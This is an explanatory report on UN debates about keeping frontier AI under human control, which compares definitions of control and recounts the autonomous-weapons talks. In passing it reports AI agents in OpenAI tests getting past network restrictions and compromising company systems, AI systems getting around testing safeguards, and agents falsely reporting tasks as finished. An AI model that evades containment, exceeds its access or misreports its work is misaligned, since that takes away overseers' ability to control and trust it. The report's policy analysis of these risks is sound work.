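# Human control over advanced AI: whether the UN should aim for it, and what it would require of oversight institutions

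## What has the UN been asked to do about control of AI?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people direct AI systems, can see what those systems are doing, and can limit or stop them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in 2024 that AI "must always be under human control". *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as one of many similar remarks. In September 2026, a group of national leaders asked UN member states to consider building an institution to keep AI under human control.

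The leaders were worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan an experiment. Developers also turn these models into AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human direction of each step. An agent asked to find the faults in a company's software opens files, runs code and tries things out, possibly for hours. No person approves each action before it happens, which is a large part of why control has become a practical question.

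### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They called for AI to "remain under human direction, oversight and control", but did not define these three terms, which mean different things.

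The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". That institution would set standards and enable verification (outside checks that states and companies do what they have promised). It would also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, or a stand-in such as computing power, that triggers extra duties.

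This last request is much milder than the statement's title. The leaders asked only for an institution to be explored, and none of the functions they listed would give it the power to forbid the training of a model, hold back its release or switch it off. The institution could convene governments once a model had passed a threshold, but the leaders did not say what the governments would do then. They asked for international oversight but left authority, the recognised right to decide that a system is limited or stopped, roughly where it is now. The request to companies also has a gap, because a company can test its own models but only a government can make testing mandatory for its competitors. The leaders did not say under whose law that would happen.

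The launch version carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list extends beyond Europe and includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open for further endorsements, and by 20 November 32 states and the Commission had endorsed it, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Those 32 states are about a sixth of the UN's 193 members.

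Which countries did not sign matters more than how many did. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), from the day after the launch, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as not having signed. The list predates later endorsements, so it may not describe the position in December. The companies that build the most capable models are overwhelmingly American and Chinese, and at the launch neither government had signed a text calling for mandatory testing from those companies.

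### What each UN organ can do with such a request

A statement that leaders sign becomes an act of the UN only if one of the UN's organs takes it up, and the UN Charter gives those organs very different powers.

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, but it can decide internal UN matters, including the budget and the creation of new bodies, and can open negotiations on a treaty. A majority could therefore set up an AI office, give it staff and tell it to publish standards, but could not oblige a state to let the office's inspectors into a data centre.

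The Security Council can make decisions that UN members must carry out under the Charter. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It has occasionally used this power to set general rules. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, requires every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. A binding Council resolution on frontier AI is therefore legally conceivable. The obstacle is that a substantive decision needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

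The Council's current search for a new Secretary-General shows how much the second condition matters. The Council is holding straw polls, which are informal secret ballots, under the same voting requirements. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, eleven of the fifteen members supported the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan, according to the leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). The post remained unfilled because two permanent members opposed her. A binding rule on AI would face the same requirements, and either of the two leading AI powers could block it alone.

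The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff, can bring a threat to peace to the Council's attention, and can convene meetings and make proposals. Guterres has often used his position to speak out. Two days after the launch of the Call for Control, he warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported. But he cannot legislate, and no government has to act on his proposals.

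States can also negotiate a treaty, inside or outside the UN, but it binds only those that join. It affects companies indirectly, through the national laws that those states pass to implement it. If the home countries of the leading developers stayed out, a treaty on frontier AI would have to rely on what the joining states control, mainly access to their own markets.

### What the General Assembly has adopted

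The Assembly has created two bodies for AI, both advisory. Johnson, in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, traces their origins to a warning from Guterres to the Assembly in 2017, an expert advisory body's call for global governance of AI in 2023, and the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which governments agreed on a mandate. In the Compact, governments also made a political but not legal commitment to promote human oversight of AI systems. Hickok and colleagues give much of the credit to the advisory body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. They have a stake in this account because their own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed an international panel while the advisory body was at work.

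In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts and not as government delegates. They review existing research on AI's capabilities and risks, and publish an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Assembly asked for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The Panel has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand data from a company, inspect a laboratory or delay a release. Its influence depends on governments acting on its findings.

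The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel's page for the report adds that governments need good evidence before they regulate, but may miss their chance if they wait until the evidence is beyond doubt. The Panel cannot solve this problem because it only assesses evidence, and acting early on incomplete evidence is a decision for someone with authority.

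The Global Dialogue is the forum where governments are supposed to discuss the Panel's findings. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and companies, researchers and civil society groups attended alongside states. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as four priorities there. He said that machines can inform high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, "but humans must decide". This is narrower than control of a frontier model, since it concerns who signs off on a decision about a person rather than whether anyone can stop the system. He also announced several initiatives that rely on voluntary support, including a child safety pledge for AI companies, a fund for AI and a network for building AI expertise in poorer countries. Johnson reported that more than 20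 countries had backed the network.

The Dialogue clearly reaches many countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participants had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it.

Texts on AI from other parts of the UN do not settle the matter either. The members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, but those subjects are discussed in separate talks.

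### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and the government of Barbados held in Bridgetown. Ministers from Norway and Finland were due to attend, along with company executives, heads of national AI safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel. The United States was sending a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. The organisers left military uses off the agenda and, as Global Issues reported beforehand, planned no negotiated outcome.

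At the close, Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to a report from the UN's news service, carried by allAfrica (2026), states would agree on safety measures, standards and testing methods, and would require a minimum of transparency. Advanced models would undergo independent evaluation and oversight, and every country would get help applying the framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

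The process has yet to begin, and finishing it within a year is plausible only because the framework is meant to be light. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said three days before the summit; countries could use it to build up their own safety arrangements. Many have little to build on. Gill cited World Bank figures that put the number of teams responding to computer security incidents at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Governments with so little capacity would benefit from common test methods and some outside help, even without legal force.

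The light version seems harder to reconcile with independent oversight of advanced models. Overseers need access to the models, which companies either grant voluntarily or must provide under the law of the country where they are based. A framework that is neither a treaty nor a regulation does not create such a law. The summit reports do not specify who the overseers would be, who would appoint them, or what would happen if a developer refused them access.

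Control came up at Bridgetown mainly through Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados and co-host. Xinhua reported her as saying that participants wanted states to back an international effort to keep humans in control of frontier models. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control. These accounts, from a co-host and a minister from one of the countries that launched the Call, are decent evidence that the idea had support among participants. They are not evidence that any state made a commitment, and they do not show whether the American or Chinese participants agreed.

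The summit issued a document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The request for talks on a framework probably belongs with the document, since Guterres spoke of "issuing a call from Bridgetown" when he made the request. But Xinhua attributes the line about human control to Mottley's summary of what participants wanted, not to the Call to Action.

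Mottley also made a demand of her own that was more concrete than anything in the Call for Control. An interviewer asked whether a frontier AI company should owe compensation when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should hold a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said of the kill switch, according to allAfrica. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, made a similar argument by video, saying that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a separate statement on AI security that came out of a summit he had hosted. Both ideas use the only leverage that countries without frontier developers have, which is their custom. That leverage is limited, because a Barbadian kill switch would end the use of a model in Barbados but would not stop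 it from running elsewhere, or stop an agent that someone directs at a Barbadian bank from abroad.

### Who will carry the request forward

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, little more than five weeks after the summit, so someone else will be in office for nearly all of the year he asked for. As of 4 December, there was no successor. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Security Council as still deadlocked after ten straw polls. Diplomats speculated that a current under-secretary-general might have to act as caretaker. Grynspan, the UN's trade chief, had the most support. The Emirati diplomat Lana Nusseibeh had fewer votes but only one permanent member against her.

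There is therefore no incoming Secretary-General whose position on AI can be compared with Guterres's. One candidate, María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador, has said that the international community reacts too slowly to the development of AI and has called for faster discussion of the rules, according to RIA Novosti's *Мир не успевает реагировать на развитие ИИ, заявила кандидат в генсеки ООН* (2026). She was not among the leading candidates in the November polls. Rafael Grossi, another candidate, heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, but three permanent members opposed him in the latest poll.

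The vacancy threatens the risk framework more than the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. The Panel and the Dialogue are backed by a General Assembly resolution, and both have work scheduled for May 2027 whoever is in charge. The risk framework has no resolution yet, and it will remain the departing Secretary-General's proposal until a group of states brings one to the Assembly.

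## What does "human control" mean?

The Call for Control lists direction, oversight and control together without explaining how they differ. The words overlap in everyday English, which rarely matters, but it becomes a problem when someone has to design an institution. Inspecting an AI laboratory requires experts and a right of entry. Ordering it to stop requires legal power, and making its computers stop requires passwords, switches and people on duty. An institution could be able to do any one of these without being able to do the others.

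### Oversight, authority and technical control

Oversight means watching, examining and questioning a system or the people who run it. Safety teams inside AI companies, outside evaluators, auditors and government safety institutes all do this. They need access to the model and its records, enough expertise to recognise problems, and enough independence to report them. Access alone is not enough. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents the company was testing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

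Suppose an outside evaluator tests a model a week before its release and finds that it can guide a beginner through breaking into a water company's control system. She warns the developer, who disagrees about how serious the problem is and releases the model on schedule. Although she did her job well, the public is no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues think most laboratories work roughly this way today, with outsiders able to ask, warn or publish but not to stop anything.

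Authority is the recognised right to decide whether to build, release, limit or stop a system. Executives and boards have it over their own company's models. Governments have it within their borders, to the extent their laws provide. Whoever holds it needs a legal basis or a clear mandate, reliable information, and people who can carry out their decisions.

Suppose a regulator has the legal power to halt any dangerous model, and orders a developer to halt one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the developer published six months earlier. The developer obeys and takes down the download page. The order is lawful but has almost no effect, because thousands of copies are already running on other people's machines in dozens of countries, and neither the developer nor the regulator knows where they are.

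Published weights are the clearest example, but a halt can fail in other ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems, human dependence and the problem of detection among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. Dependence could keep a regulator from halting a model even when the developer holds the only copy. If a country's hospitals use the model to schedule operations, officials may not dare to enforce an order to shut it down.

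Technical control is the practical ability to direct, limit or stop a system, regardless of who has the right to do so. Developers and the companies that run data centres have most of it. Customers have a little, because they can cut off an agent's access to their own accounts. Technical control depends on reliable limits, a shutdown that the system cannot get around, and someone in place to act in time.

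Human control requires rules for using an off switch as well as the switch itself. Suppose an engineer on the night shift can end a training run with one command, and she sees an agent contacting a server it has no business contacting. Ending the run would throw away days of expensive computing, no rule allows her to do it, and her manager is asleep, so she waits. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's answer to a similar problem, the andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to stop the whole factory. The cord is simple equipment, and it works because nobody may punish the worker who pulls it. Rules are also needed because the person holding a switch could otherwise shut down a service that thousands of people need, or keep a harmful one running, and be accountable to nobody.

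| | Who usually holds it | What it needs | What goes wrong when it stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Company safety teams, outside evaluators, auditors, government safety institutes | Access, expertise, independence | The evaluator finds a danger, warns the developer, and the release goes ahead |
| Authority | Executives and boards over their own models; governments within their borders | A legal basis or clear mandate, reliable information, people able to carry out the order | The regulator orders a halt, and copies of the model keep running |
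| Technical control | Developers and data-centre operators; customers to a small degree | Limits that hold, a shutdown that works, someone present in time | The engineer dares not use the switch, or uses it and answers to nobody |

### When have humans lost control?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says people have lost control of an AI system acting autonomously when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The Panel's experts used this definition in a brief on the OpenAI tests, in which agents got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

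The word "reliably" is important because, although people did stop the agents in the end, the Panel concluded that this gives no assurance about more capable ones. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might come, according to its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

The word "or" causes more trouble because it can be read two ways. On a strict reading, the definition covers only cases where humans can no longer do any of the three things, but on a loose reading, losing one is enough. OpenAI never lost control in the strict sense, because its staff could still shut the agents down, though it did for a while in the loose sense, because the agents were pursuing goals that conflicted with what people intended. The Panel called the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control, which suits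 the strict reading better. A rule based on the definition would have to specify which reading applies. If a duty began only when nobody can direct, constrain or stop a system, it would come too late to be useful. If it began whenever an agent departs from its instructions, it would apply to a great many ordinary software faults.

The definition also concerns only the relation between people and a machine, so an AI system that faithfully obeyed one unaccountable executive would count as fully under control. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to this focus. It argues that the OpenAI incident was a failure of corporate oversight, and that the Panel, by treating it mainly as a failure of the model, neglected the familiar remedy of holding companies liable. This criticism seems right about the definition but a little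 unfair to the brief, since the Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Liability gives a company a reason to keep its agents contained, but the company may still not know how to do so.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action while this can still change the outcome. Those who hold this capacity must also answer for failing to act when they should have. The ability to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a stop is not control by itself.

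They then distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. It depends on technical control, which the regulator facing thousands of downloaded copies lacks. But technical control does not guarantee institutional control, and the company with the hesitant night-shift engineer has only the former.

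The most useful thing Rosenbacke and colleagues add is a time requirement. The right to stop a model next month is useless if the harm happens today, and some decisions allow no second attempt. Their paper's opening summary calls for someone who can both stop a system and reverse it. Their fuller definition sensibly leaves out reversal, because nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Humans control a decision like publishing weights only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand.

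Rosenbacke and colleagues' exclusion of audits may seem harsh. A company's financial auditor cannot close the company either, yet lenders and regulators act on the auditor's report, and managers know they do. An evaluator's report could work the same way if someone with authority had to respond to it. This is an argument for connecting oversight to authority, which Rosenbacke and colleagues would probably accept.

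*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), endorsed by trade unions, religious organisations and AI safety groups, defines control more briefly, as humans having the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". Under this definition, a regulator whose orders have no effect lacks control, and so does an engineer who could stop a system but is not allowed to. "Proscribe" adds the power to forbid a system before it exists, which is missing from the Panel's list. The declaration also uses "independent oversight" to mean bodies that can prohibit and override systems, not just monitor them. It does not specify which humans should hold these powers or how quickly they must be able to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more exact on both points.

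### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) acknowledge in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition. The most developed philosophical account is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). They began with the older question of what control people must have over their own actions to be fairly held responsible for them.

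The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered that a person's way of deciding must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to go. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and turned Fischer and Ravizza's answer into two conditions.

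The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would behave differently if those people had different reasons, or if the facts changed in a way that mattered to them. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* emphasises how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, intentions and goals, whereas engineers usually treat control as a causal link, in which the driver turns the wheel and the car turns.

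Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the test with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly by relying on the snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an AI agent's record of good behaviour does not show that it is tracking anybody's reasons, because it may not yet have faced circumstances that would make it misbehave. Testers have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes in the right way.

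This condition also covers stop orders. If the people in charge have a strong reason to halt the system and it carries on, it has failed to track that reason. A system that ignored an off switch would therefore hardly meet the condition, even though the condition does not mention one.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Blame can trace back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive well at the time of the crash but was able to decide not to drink.

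A system can fail here even if everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. The same problem could arise between a frontier AI developer and a bank that buys its agents.

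Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, which is why she is guilty. The conditions also do not settle whose reasons count. They could be the user's, the designer's or the legislature's, depending on the norms that apply. Two governments could endorse the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular model meets it, because one thinks the model should respond to its user's reasons and the other thinks it should respond to the state's.

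### A secretary that runs itself

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

Over a week, the agent turns down several meetings. Each refusal makes sense, because the slot was taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators book well ahead, so the agent mostly refuses students who want supervision. The group leader cares a great deal about supervising her students and would be appalled by this pattern, but she would not have seen it in any single refusal.

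Baum and colleagues describe this by distinguishing proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distal reasons, which are broader plans, values and commitments. The agent tracks her proximal reasons well ("this hour is taken") but not her commitment to her students. It fails the counterfactual test because it would have declined the same meetings even if she cared nothing for her students.

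Whether the agent meets the tracing condition depends on the people around it. Suppose the group leader accepts responsibility for whatever is sent in her name but doesn't know that the agent ranks late requests low, while the supplier's engineers know about the ranking but regard her diary as her responsibility. Then nobody meets the condition, for the same reason as with the programmers and the commanders. She could meet it by learning how the agent sets priorities, and the supplier could help by making this easy to find out.

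### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe human involvement in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human is in the loop if the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Humans are out of the loop if the system acts with nobody watching, or too fast for anybody to step in.

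The terms describe where a person stands and do not form a scale from full control to none. A person in the loop may control very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote an example from Horowitz and Scharre of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual causes: too little information, too little time, and choices presented in a way that can bias the operator's answer. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a similar point about people who supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

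At the other end, people can control a system without approving each action it takes. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and pilots defer to them by default in a split-second emergency. The pilot can still override the system, and is supposed to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow this. Much of the control is exercised before the emergency, through the design, the inspection and the rules for overriding.

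The secretary agent shows why requiring approval for every action is often a poor aim. At three dozen items an hour, the group leader would get 288 approval requests in an eight-hour day. She would either do the agent's job herself or click "yes" without reading. Monitoring the agent on the loop would not help much, since attention drifts and the pattern of refusals appears only over days.

Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise most of her control before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which commitments it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must refer a decision to her. Afterwards, she reviews what it did over a longer period, finds the neglected students, and changes the instructions. Some researchers call this position "over the loop". While the agent is working, she makes only the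 decisions it refers to her under those instructions.

This is control only if the agent responds to the instructions and she can find out whether it did. Neither is certain. Baum and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers attacked working agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In one, agents reported a task as finished when it was not. An owner who checks only the agent's own account would miss that. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if it cannot meet the conditions for this sort of control.

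Liu and Xu suggest a simpler division based on risk. AI systems could decide low-risk routine matters alone and make proposals under human supervision where the risk is moderate. For high-risk tasks such as controlling a surgical robot, a human would make the final decision. This is a sensible use of human attention when people can tell in advance which actions are risky. It works less well for agents, because harm may come from a combination of steps that each look routine. Opening a file, running a script and contacting a server would each be classed as low-risk, but together they can amount to a break-in.

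### One action, one system, or the course of AI

People who call for human control may mean control over things of very different scale. The smallest is a single action, such as sending an email or refusing a loan. Guterres was speaking about this level when he told the Geneva meeting in July that humans must decide in justice, healthcare and policing.

Control of a system is broader and covers whether a developer releases a model, which tools the model may use, and whether someone can withdraw it later. Nearly all the definitions above concern this kind of control. As the secretary agent shows, people can control a system without controlling each of its actions. Approving each action also does not give someone control of the system, since a clerk who signs off every decision a model proposes may have no say in whether the office uses the model.

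The largest matter to control is the course of AI development: how capable the systems become, how fast, and how much of society people hand over to them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the worst outcome at this level as permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and any realistic means of regaining it. They add that delegating tasks to AI, even important ones, is different as long as people keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

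Humans could control every AI system well and still not control the overall course of AI development. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each AI company can slow its own work but none can slow the others, and that the same is true of countries. Every developer might keep its own models under control while the whole field moved faster than any of them thought wise. Of the definitions compared here, only the Declaration's comes with a demand about the overall course of development. Its endorsers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Whether people should have that much control, and which people, is a separate dispute.

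### What the Call for Control leaves open

In the English text on the Finnish President's website, the leaders want AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control". Oversight is the easiest of the three to interpret. Direction presumably means setting a system's goals and keeping it to them, which is close to tracking. Control is harder to interpret because it could be a general term that includes the other two, or it could mean something separate, most naturally the ability to limit or stop a system. The phrase does not include authority.

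Their requests do not clear this up, because they deal almost entirely with oversight. The leaders do not ask that anyone have the power to act on evaluators' findings, or that developers show they can shut down a model. Granting every request in the Call could still leave humans without control as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it, because many people might be well informed but unable to stop anything.

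The text also leaves unclear at what level control would apply. The title refers to models, which suggests control of systems. The proposal to convene states when models cross capability thresholds suggests that the leaders were also thinking about the course of development, but they did not name a threshold. A government could endorse the text while meaning only that its own ministries will keep a person in the loop.

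The word "remain" also implies that humans have control now, yet a few lines earlier the leaders had cited AI systems that got around their safeguards. The two statements are compatible on the strict reading of the Panel's definition, since people could still stop those systems. On the loose reading, developers had already lost control at least once before the leaders asked to keep it.

The appeal was one page long and 22 people had to sign it, so it was unlikely to define its terms, and some of the vagueness probably helped to collect the signatures. But it would be hard to leave the question of who should have control to later drafting, because "human" control can mean control by any human, including a chief executive with a private switch. The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the aim as keeping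 the most advanced models "ihmiskunnan hallinnassa", under the control of humanity. A company could meet the English wording by itself, with good engineering and a responsible person in charge, but to meet the Finnish wording it would also have to give people outside the company a say in what it does.

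## What have the UN's talks on autonomous weapons shown?

Governments have already tried to make human control an international rule for autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack a target without a person stepping in. Diplomats have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules. No other UN process has spent as long discussing what human control should require in practice.

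### From a campaign phrase to a diplomatic text

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group, which used it in a 2013 critique of UK policy on autonomous weapons. The group wanted people to have such control over every individual attack. It chose the word "meaningful" to rule out cases where an operator presses a button by reflex. It did not define how much control was enough, and left that to governments and, later, philosophers.

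A few months earlier, in November 2012, the US Department of Defense had issued a directive requiring weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials argued that judgement matters more than control, because an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions without thinking. Article 36's worry about the button is more or less the same. The two sides differ more on timing. A commander can finish exercising her judgement before launch, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still intervene afterwards. The "appropriate" standard is also easy to meet, since the appropriate level for some weapons could be very low.

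Both phrases ended up in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols restricting particular weapons. Its parties held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

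In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the American and Russian militaries could accept without changing their practices. Under them, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

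Later texts were more specific. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists, among the points under discussion, a duty on states to ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context. By 2023 fourteen parties, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, had submitted a complete draft protocol, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The parties as a whole were not ready for that and asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

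From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked towards this with a draft that he revised after each round of talks. His formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combined the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and dropped "meaningful". In September 2025 delegates were still debating what the formula meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later, campaigners held an event beside the talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

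### What the draft would ask of a commander

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to make the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" is vague, but a list of practical measures follows.

Suppose a commander wants to send out a drone that will circle over a battlefield and destroy air-defence radars by itself. Under the December draft, her government should ensure that:

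- a person within a responsible chain of command assesses whether the attack is lawful;
- she limits the types of target the drone may attack, how long it may operate, over what area, and how many attacks it may make;
- the drone cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning as it flies;
- someone can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself;
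- it stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The commander could do all this without seeing the radar that the drone destroys. She would be out of the loop at the moment of attack, but the draft would still treat her as exercising control, mainly by setting the boundaries beforehand. The government has further duties, such as testing the weapon in realistic simulations, training the people who use it, giving them interfaces they can understand, and countering automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily).

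The draft's wording is weaker than its list suggests. States "should" ensure human judgement and control, while it "is prohibited" to use a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The firm prohibitions mostly restate international humanitarian law, the existing law of war, and the new and specific material about human control is largely advice.

The measures are much easier to check than the formula above them. Two officers could disagree about whether a commander's control was meaningful, but they could look up whether the drone had a forty-minute limit and test whether it came down when the time ran out. However, the draft leaves that checking to the state that owns the drone. States would conduct their own legal reviews, share their practices voluntarily, and investigate their own incidents.

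### How the group reached consensus

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a few days later, records delegates' opinions of the report. The agreed elements included a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and a requirement for control and human judgement, and In den Bosch called them "a monumental result". The American delegate praised the group's progress on "the human element".

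The Austrian delegate was less happy, complaining that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. The French delegate listed several missing subjects, including limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, also concluded that wording on human control and protection had been dropped.

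So the group kept the general principle but lost some of the detail. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the result as an incomplete record of the progress made, but a good enough basis for starting negotiations.

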